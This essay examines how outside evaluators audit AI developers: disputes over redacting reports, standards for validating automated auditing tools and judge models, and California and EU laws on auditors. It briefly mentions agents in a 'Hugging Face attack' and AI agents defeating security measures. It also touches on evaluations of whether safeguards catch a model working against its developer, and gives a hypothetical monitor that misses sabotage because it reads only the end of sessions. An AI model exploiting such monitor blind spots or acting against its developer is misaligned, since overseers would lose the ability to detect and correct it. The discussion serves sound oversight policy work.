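An outside evaluator can check a secret tool and tell the public what it found if the developer lets it publish. Until autumn 2026, OpenAI openly reserved the right to refuse. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it reviewed and approved evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The contract excerpts it released required written approval before publication and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI also said it never made payment depend on an assessment's results.

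The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of this kind of control. According to Reuters, OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood Research. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings.

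On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that evaluators should work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's and publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

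Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that not all of its discussions involved seeking significant control. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

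The arrangements that OpenAI announced on 16 November put some of this in writing. They matter for automated auditing because several of the assessments examine OpenAI's own tools. Transluce will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developer. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a study of OpenAI's monitors.

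*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

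These are better terms than a general right of approval, but critics doubt that they are enough. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and added that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

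By this point, both companies had publicly accepted that they may redact secrets but not unfavourable findings. The remaining dispute is over information that is both secret and unfavourable. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor misses 40% of sabotage in long sessions because it reads only the last few pages of each. The developer could fairly ask to remove the explanation, since it shows users how to avoid detection. It could also claim that the 40% figure is proprietary, which would keep readers from learning that the monitor has a serious weakness. If the company decides what counts as secret, its promise not to remove unfavourable findings is hard to enforce.

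Redacting the evidence is especially damaging when the evaluator has used AI to analyse it. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, found that their AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If readers can't see the transcripts, they have to trust that the evaluators caught their tools' errors.

### Recording each redaction

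An investor who advises large companies proposed a compromise in a column for the Financial Express. Where publication could enable harm, an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reason for each redaction and any serious disagreement. An invented entry for the monitor might read:

> Redaction 12 removes one sentence on which parts of a session the monitor reads. The developer requested it because the sentence could help users evade detection. Readers can see the 40% miss rate but not its cause. The evaluator agrees with the redaction.

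Such a record would reveal patterns that the redactions alone would hide. If a developer cited security for 3 redactions and trade secrets for 40, most of them in the section on missed faults, readers would have reason to be suspicious. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions already serves part of this purpose. The column's proposal goes further by taking the final decision on redactions away from the company, although someone would still have to choose and pay the independent reviewer.

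The record won't show what evaluators choose to leave out. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. Publishing the agreed questions before the work starts would help a little, because readers could see which ones the final report doesn't answer.

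## What standards exist for validating these tools?

A standard for auditing tools would set in advance what evidence an evaluator must produce about its tool, so that nobody has to negotiate this after an unwelcome finding. Standards can apply to the AI system, the organisation that audits it, or the tool that organisation uses. For the charity's bookkeeping assistant, a system standard might require the developer to test whether the assistant hides its mistakes. An auditor standard might require the evaluator to be independent of the developer and have trained staff. A tool standard would require the evaluator to show how often its auditing agent and judge find hidden mistakes, and how often they report one that isn't there.

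Most existing texts cover AI systems or auditors, not the tools auditors use. A standard for auditors can't replace one for tools, because an independent evaluator with excellent staff can still use a judge model that misses most omissions. The guidance closest to a tool standard is voluntary and deals mainly with judge models and transcript scanners rather than auditing agents.

### Texts about AI systems and auditors

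ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes both this standard and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as mainly for organisations' internal use. The paper proposes a framework for outside assessors that combines interviews, a rubric of best practices and a report template borrowing from business accounting. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance. An auditing tool is also an AI system, so an assessor could apply the framework to one, but would still need models with known faults to test the tool on.

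ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, but it does not cover the accuracy of a judge model. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, is more useful here because it requires a laboratory to validate the methods it develops and to check whether later changes undermine that validation. But it applies to every kind of laboratory, so an evaluator would have to decide what counts as a valid test of an auditing agent.

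AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the network's public launch, announced AEF-1 as a new standard for independent evaluations. Independence is a property of the evaluator, not its software, so AEF-1 belongs with the texts about auditors.

NIST is also drafting two general texts about testing AI systems. One is a "zero draft", a proposal that NIST writes and submits to a standards body. NIST took comments on an outline until September 2025 and wants the text to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. It expects zero drafts to change further if standards bodies take them up. The other, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is an initial public draft that was open for comment until 6 October. It describes a four-stage method for an organisation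 to design its own assessment of an AI system.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an outside audit of an advanced AI developer deserves. At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

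AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

The levels mostly reflect the auditor's access, the breadth of the audit and how much the auditor has to trust the company. They don't measure how well the auditor's tools work. Suppose two evaluators work at AAL-2 and search the same 10,000 internal transcripts, 50 of which show deception. If one evaluator's judge finds 45 of the 50 and the other's finds 20, the first audit is much more useful, even though both have the same level. An audit report would need to give the tool's error rates next to the level.

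Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, so that different auditors apply them consistently and can keep monitoring a system as it changes. They also want auditors to ensure that their tests measure the right thing under realistic conditions, and to protect the criteria against gaming. An evaluator still has to turn these principles into tests with sample sizes and pass marks. They call standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent", and list high quality standards among the most urgent needs, because audits could otherwise become a checkbox exercise.

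Hiding a test's prompts from developers to prevent gaming can make the test harder to check. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a pilot involving AVERI, the auditing organisation that Miles Brundage leads, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This stops Google from tuning a model to those prompts, but someone else then has to look for ambiguous prompts and wrong answer keys, which outsiders could point out with SWE-bench Verified.

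The paper suggests creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also keep a secret set of models with known faults and test each auditor's tools on them, although that goes beyond the paper's proposal.

### Guidance on automated evaluation

NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and marks the results. It sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST presented it as an initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. Other guidance still cited this draft in July.

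That guidance was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network brings together nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, and the European Union. Its guide builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about judges:

- Evaluators should decide explicitly whether to automate the marking, because automation favours whatever machines can easily score.
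- They should compare a judge's scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and do the same for any AI scanner that searches transcripts.
- They should label each version of an evaluation and keep the judge's logs, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

The provider matters because two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so a judge can change even if its name stays the same.

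The guide also warns against tuning a test and reporting its results on the same data. It suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final measurement. This advice concerns the model under test, but it applies equally to choosing a judge. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner built to detect contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer. The researchers tried three judge models and made many unsatisfactory revisions before settling on Claude Opus 4.6. If a team compares three judges on the same 50 labelled transcripts, and each judge's true accuracy is 80%, the best of the three scores will average about 85% by luck alone. The team needs fresh transcripts to measure its chosen judge's accuracy.

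An evaluator can also easily meet the guide's main requirement for judges without learning much, because it sets no sample size or pass mark. They could have people label 20 randomly chosen transcripts, find that the judge agreed on 18, and call the judge validated. The true agreement rate could then be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If 2% of transcripts are bad, there is also a two-thirds chance that the sample contains no bad ones, so it can't be used to measure sensitivity.

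*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. This guide, written by researchers at UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and elsewhere, covers automated scanners and advises people who read transcripts to oversample rare but important categories. Validators could do the same, using a random sample to measure false alarms and a second sample rich in suspected faults to measure misses. Dubois and colleagues say that this kind of analysis still lacks a standardised approach.

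The Network's guide also excludes much of what an auditing agent such as Petri does: adversarial probing, tests of agents, and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It does note that many of its practices also suit agents. An evaluator can use the guide's advice on judges for the scoring half of Petri, but the guide includes no test of whether the auditor creates situations that would reveal a fault.

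There is also no settled answer on how many times to repeat a test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The researchers' own study gave 14 models each task five times and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. Auditing agents are AI agents too, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a more capable model will give more repeatable verdicts.

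### A standard that laboratories could meet without adequate tests

Probabilistic genotyping software, which US courts already rely on, has a formal validation standard. It interprets DNA mixtures, such as one swabbed from a shoe several people have worn. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture, and the software returns a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if someone else did. By March 2025, forensic laboratories had used one such program, STRmix, in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

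The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020. It covers tests by the software's developer and tests that each laboratory must run before using the software in casework. The laboratory's tests should establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably. For example, if a laboratory has tested DNA mixtures from up to three people, a result from a five-person mixture falls outside its range. In at least two cases, federal courts have excluded results because they fell outside the range.

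*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares ASB 018 with five laboratories' published validation reports. All five reports could be read as compliant, but all fell short of the standard's goals. Under the standard, laboratories should test the whole process, including the people who use the software, but the reported tests mostly measured the software alone. Laboratories should also set limits on use where they have observed failures, but these laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims.

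Jin and colleagues attribute this to the standard's wording. ASB 018 leaves important terms undefined and tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" various factors, which they can do with little or no testing. Courts may still give weight to compliance. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results. Judges may ask fewer hard questions about a program that has met a standard than about an untested one.

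The study shows that readers can't infer from compliance with this standard that software was adequately tested. It examined five public reports and didn't retest the software, so it doesn't show that any result in a criminal case was wrong.

### How far the comparison carries

Auditing tools share several of the features that caused trouble with probabilistic genotyping software. A court can't tell whether a likelihood ratio is right by looking at it, and a regulator has the same problem with a clean audit score. Results also depend on the user's choices, such as a forensic analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a DNA sample, or an evaluator's choice of seed instructions, rubric and judge. The developer's tests therefore don't establish how a tool performs when another organisation uses it, which is why ASB 018 also requires each laboratory to run its own.

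The idea of an operational range also applies well to auditing tools. For example, an evaluator could state that it had validated its tool only on conversations of up to 30 turns.

In other respects, auditing agents are harder to validate than genotyping software. A laboratory can test the software on a mixture of DNA from known people, so it knows the right answer, and the mixture will behave like any other. A fault planted in an AI model may not resemble a natural one so closely, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Genotyping software also answers a narrow question, while an auditing agent may have to find a fault that nobody has described. Even a well-written standard for auditing agents would therefore leave more doubt than one for genotyping software.

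A standard should be worded so that an outsider can check whether an evaluator complied. If a future standard were worded as "evaluators should consider false alarms on models without faults", an evaluator could comply by writing a paragraph explaining that false alarms are unlikely. A better requirement would be: "Run the tool on at least 59 different models without the fault, report every accusation, and state the highest false-positive rate compatible with the result."

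### What a validation report would contain

No single source describes everything a validation report for an auditing tool should contain, so the table combines the main items from the guides and research. Its results are invented, for a tool that looks for dishonest bookkeeping assistants.

| Item | Example entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Finding assistants that hide their own errors, in English conversations of up to 30 turns | The Network asks for this in evaluations generally |
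| Exact version | Auditor, judge, provider, rubric, seeds and settings | Proposed by the Network |
| Judge compared with people | Error rates on 400 hand-labelled transcripts that nobody used for tuning | Comparison proposed by the Network; sample size inferred |
| Known faults | Found the fault in 32 of 40 altered models | Proposed by Marks and colleagues, who introduced the auditing game |
| False alarms | Accused 1 of 60 models without the fault | Inferred |
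| Repeatability | Same verdict in two runs for 92 of the 100 models | Repeated runs proposed for the model under test; use for the tool inferred |
| Limits | Not tested on longer sessions or on models trained to evade it | A goal of ASB 018 that Jin and colleagues found unmet |
| Retesting | Results lapse if the auditor, judge or rubric changes | Brundage and colleagues propose expiry for audit findings; use for the tool inferred |

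The entries should give counts as well as percentages, because small samples leave wide uncertainty. Finding 32 of 40 faults is a sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure could be from about 64% to 91%. One false alarm in 60 fault-free cases is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 9%. If 50 of 1,000 assistants on the market hide their errors, about 72% of those the tool flags would be hiding errors at the measured rates, but only about 32% would be if the false-positive rate were 9%.

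The reference answers used to score a tool also need checking. The Princeton researchers found that scoring errors in a customer-service benchmark had made some agents look overconfident by penalizing them for being sure of correct answers. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent scored better at judging when it was likely to be right. Similarly, if a fault that researchers tried to plant in one of the 40 altered models never took hold, the report would wrongly count the tool's failure to find it as a miss.

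Two runs per model are enough to show that a tool's results aren't repeatable, but not why. The auditor may have held a different conversation each time, or the judge may have scored similar conversations differently. An evaluator can separate these causes by having the judge score each transcript twice. NIST's AI 800-3 offers statistical models that often measure the uncertainty of benchmark results more precisely than current techniques. NIST demonstrated these statistical models on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and they would need to be adapted for audits.

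The amount of retesting depends on what has changed. If the judge is new, the evaluator can rescore the saved transcripts from the 100 models, which takes little compute. If the auditor is new, it has to hold all the conversations again. If the target is a new kind of model, the evaluator would need some test models built on it, even if the evaluator's software hasn't changed, because a judge's error rates can vary from one target to another, as Fiedler found.

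The total can also stay the same when the individual results change. With a new judge, the tool might still find 32 of the 40 faults but miss a different eight, including every case in which the assistant left something out. The report should therefore compare the old and new results for each model.

Most of the report could be public, because nothing in the table requires sensitive details such as data on chemical weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to withhold such details but state an evaluation's purpose and methods clearly.

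### Would a fixed standard age too quickly?

Models change much faster than standards do. The comment period alone for NIST's AI 800-2 lasted 60 days, longer than the six weeks between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluation has to keep pace with model updates. A standard that took years to write might require testing judges that nobody uses any more, and evaluators might spend their effort complying with it instead of looking for new kinds of failure.

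Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether refusals explained some models' low scores on cybersecurity tasks, so they searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but people who read the transcripts saw that models refused in many other ways and that the wording varied, especially between generations of models. A standard that prescribed the word list would have become less useful with each new generation.

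But a standard can specify the evidence and leave the method open. If a standard had required evaluators to compare any refusal detector with human labels and report the share of refusals it missed, the word list would have failed. The same requirement would work for an AI judge or any later method. The standard can also be revised. According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft acknowledges that the science is developing rapidly and promises updates. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have audit findings expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold.

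This reply is persuasive for test methods, but it also tempts standards writers to keep the whole standard flexible, and flexibility allowed laboratories to comply with ASB 018 after so little testing. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards name who is responsible, the minimum work they must do and the steps in between. They also advise writers to involve people other than the standard's users, since users tend to want flexibility. A standard for auditing tools could sensibly fix the minimum number of test models and the results that evaluators must report, while letting evaluators choose the auditor, judge and prompts.

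Even with a written standard, the test models would become outdated. *AuditBench* planted most of its faults in Llama 3.3 70B, and an agent that finds them may do worse on newer targets that recognise tests more easily. Somebody would have to keep building new models with known faults, keep some of them secret and pay for the work.

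## Do laws or agreed principles govern transparency about these tools?

A law could specify who must do that work and who sees the results. By late November 2026, California had passed two laws about the organisations that audit AI systems, and the EU had rules in force on how developers evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. Neither California law requires auditors to measure how often their tools are wrong. The EU rules come closer by calling for valid evaluations, but they don't specify which error rates developers must report.

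### California's two laws on auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first law, which requires an auditor applying for designation to tell California's Government Operations Agency which benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. An applicant that relied on Petri would presumably have to name it. The applicant must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application, but these needn't show that the tool works. For example, an auditor could prove that it uses a particular judge model without having compared that model's judgments with people's.

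The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It could require more from applicants, such as their tools' results on models with known faults, or it could accept a list of tools.

The agency receives the full application, but the Legislature does not. Each designated organisation must report to both annually, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report only has to summarise the organisation's methods and list changes to its application, governance and funding. An auditor that replaced its judge model a month after filing one report could wait 11 months to disclose the change. The law requires the agency to publish its criteria, but not the applications.

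SB 813 is stricter about redactions. An organisation that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. This resembles the record of redactions proposed in the Financial Express column, except that the auditor makes the final decision.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is voluntary, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, so developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. They may still want to, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The injured party would then have good reason to ask how accurate the auditor's tools were.

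AB 1405 is the closest California comes to requiring auditors to disclose validation. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit covered by the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), each auditor must file a standard operating procedure that describes "the basis for any claims" it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. The agency then publishes the procedure.

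But an auditor that makes no such claims has nothing to describe, and even an accurate description of a claim's basis can be unhelpful. For example, an auditor whose judge performed like the one in the charity example could advertise "95% agreement with human reviewers" and describe that comparison accurately without mentioning that most of the judge's flags were false alarms. Auditors may also redact trade secrets, and AB 1405, unlike SB 813, doesn't require them to explain the redactions.

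The full audit report goes to the audited company and must include the results, the evidence for them and the audit's limitations, such as systems the auditor couldn't see. The auditor has to keep its records for ten years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or send it to the state. A charity choosing a bookkeeping assistant could look up the auditor's procedure on the state's website but would have no right to see the findings.

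The law applies to auditors who work on behalf of a third party and assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so many uses of auditing tools fall outside it. For example, a developer that runs Petri on its own model doesn't have to register. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but no such standard covers auditing agents yet, so auditors have little guidance on them.

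Earlier drafts of both bills would have given outsiders more to check. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes a version of that bill that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final text includes neither. According to the committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the first version of AB 1405 called for a procedure detailed enough for a third party to assess the audits. A later draft would have opened the registry in 2027, two years earlier than the final law does.

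California's older law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't specifically require them to describe the tools used in those assessments. Legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030 but, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dropped the requirement in response to the bill's opponents.

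### The EU and the rest of the United States

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Developers must also document their evaluation criteria, their metrics and how they identify limitations, and the Commission's AI Office can demand these documents.

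Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself), external validity (the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. A judge model that missed half of all deception would make an evaluation of honesty internally invalid, so developers that follow the code have a reason to measure their judges' errors. However, the code doesn't set a separate test for judges or auditing agents. The AI Office receives the developer's full report on the model, while the public may get a summary.

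New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) lists it with the EU Act, SB 53 and a Connecticut law as signs that evaluation will become a core part of how governments oversee advanced AI. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would add testing requirements to federal law.

### What California's experts recommended in November

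Newsom also asked a group of experts how the state should update its AI safety laws. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting the state's emergency services office and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

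Regulators would see much more under this plan than they will under AB 1405. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, says that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

The plan would also make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical expertise. The group also wants the state to consider assigning auditors itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

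When each organisation writes its own test procedures, the quality of its tools is especially important. If the state's standard says that an assistant must not hide its errors, one organisation might have its judge read the whole transcript, while another might show its judge only the final message, where an omission would be invisible. Both tests would implement the standard, but only the first could catch the bookkeeping assistant. The state could prevent this by including validation of the tools in its baseline standards.

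Newsom's AI safety recommendations aren't binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The voluntary texts of autumn 2026

The evaluators' letter, with more than 200 signatures, is mainly about protecting evaluators from the companies that hire them. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that, besides editorial control, the signatories want evaluators to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that several groups examine each company, all with the same access as its own safety staff. A second group with different tools might also catch what the first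 missed.

The same report covers a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Nearly 30 countries support it, according to Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, thinks mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the statement's guidelines.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could hire an external auditor as promised and still get unreliable verdicts if nobody checked the auditor's tools.

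A day earlier, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh had published the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would collect fees from companies that opted in, accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks, and assign them to audits. Siegel Singh compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Similarly, a developer that picks its own auditor can choose the one whose automated judge raises the fewest flags. Random assignment would prevent that, and the accreditation benchmarks could include a test on models with planted faults. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding.

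### What the texts require

The table compares what these laws and proposals say about five kinds of information.

| Text | Tool's identity | Tool's version | Error rates | Conflicts of interest | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Technologies and methods, given to the agency | Changes to the application, reported yearly | No | Auditors must manage them | Auditors must describe and justify them |
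| AB 1405 | Operating procedure, published | Update within 90 days of a material change | Only the basis for any accuracy claims | Auditors with serious conflicts may not do the audit | Allowed for trade secrets, without explanation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluation methods, available to the AI Office | No separate duty | Evaluations must be valid, but no rates specified | Some evaluations need independent outsiders | Full report to the AI Office, summary for the public |
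| California's November recommendations | No mention | No mention | No mention | Auditors could lose their licence | Regulators would get unredacted findings |
| Evaluators' letter | No mention | No mention | No mention | Evaluators should disclose and reduce them | Evaluators should keep editorial control |
| Joint statement | No mention | No mention | No mention | Calls for independent evaluations | No mention |
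| Proposed federal clearinghouse | No mention | No mention | Minimum benchmarks for auditors, not specifically for tools | Neutral assignment of auditors | No mention |

None of these texts explicitly requires an auditor to publish its tool's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and they differ on nearly everything else about the tool. On this evidence, no common principles yet govern transparency about automated auditing tools.

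"No mention" in the table covers only announcements, summaries and press reports, and the full documents may say more. The comparison also doesn't establish what New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the White House accord require of auditing tools. A strict rule in one of them would be a useful precedent, but it wouldn't amount to common principles.

### Why there are no common principles

Auditing tools change quickly, which makes it hard to write rules about them. Petri gained 70 scenarios, a realism filter and a new owner within eight months of its release, and California's registry won't open until 2029. This is a good reason not to name a particular tool or pass mark in a statute, but a weaker reason not to require disclosure, because auditors can update what they disclose. AB 1405 gives them 90 days to do so, which is slow for these tools. An auditor that replaced its judge model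 every six weeks could do so three times before it had to report the first change.

The audited company may also own or supply the tool. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI donated the roughly $400,000 in computing credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's AI analysts came from the same family of models as the agents that took part in the attack. Readers need to know about this relationship because closely related models may overlook the same things, although it doesn't make the findings wrong.

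It is unclear how California's laws would treat such an arrangement. AB 1405 prohibits relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence but allows reasonable payment, and free use of the audited company's own model could count as either. Neither law explicitly requires an auditor to disclose that the audited company supplied its tool.

Outsiders know little about internal monitors partly because companies own them. Ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because there are no common transparency principles for open-source tools such as Petri either.

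The risk of gaming is an even weaker explanation for why the existing texts mostly don't address error rates. Overall error rates give a developer little to exploit, so if gaming were the main obstacle, the texts would probably require those rates and protect the test scenarios.

A stronger explanation is that no body has the authority to set common rules. California's agency can regulate auditors in California, and the EU's AI Office can oversee developers that sell in Europe, but neither can bind the other. The US has no federal equivalent. The Federation of American Scientists argues that Congress should create a way to oversee private auditors because recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

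California may have left error rates out of its own laws partly because legislators were responding to a different problem. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days after the two laws, refers to people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI and to AI agents defeating security measures. Those events are a more obvious reason to ask who should check AI companies than to ask how often a judge model is wrong. Political bargaining probably mattered too. All three California bills lost provisions before they passed, although there is direct evidence only for SB 53 that legislators removed an audit duty to satisfy opponents.

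### Agree now, or wait?

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging the quality of auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. A charity might reasonably assume that a registered auditor's tools work, although the state will have to say on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

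A rule written too early could make auditors test for the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

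A legal duty can also encourage minimal effort. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a co-author of both papers, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that commission an assessment to satisfy a law tend to do only what it requires. A loosely worded validation standard has already allowed this in DNA laboratories.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that can inform later rules. The same approach would suit auditing tools. If auditors published their error rates now, regulators would have some basis for choosing a pass mark in a few years, whereas without those rates Bennett's objection will be just as strong in 2029.

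The timetable is another reason to act soon. California's agency must write its criteria for verification organisations by 2028, Newsom has told it to speed up work on both laws, and the Legislature may take up the November recommendations early in 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Changing the first set of rules will be more expensive once auditors have built their procedures and contracts around them.

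Much of the disagreement depends on what the principles would contain. Bennett's argument is strong against a pass mark, such as a rule that every tool must find 80% of planted faults. Nobody knows which planted faults best resemble real ones, so a tool could pass and still be poor at finding real faults. Her argument is weaker against a rule that auditors must disclose which tool and version they used, how they tested it and what errors they found. An auditor can follow that rule whatever method it uses, and one that has never tested its tool can comply by saying so.

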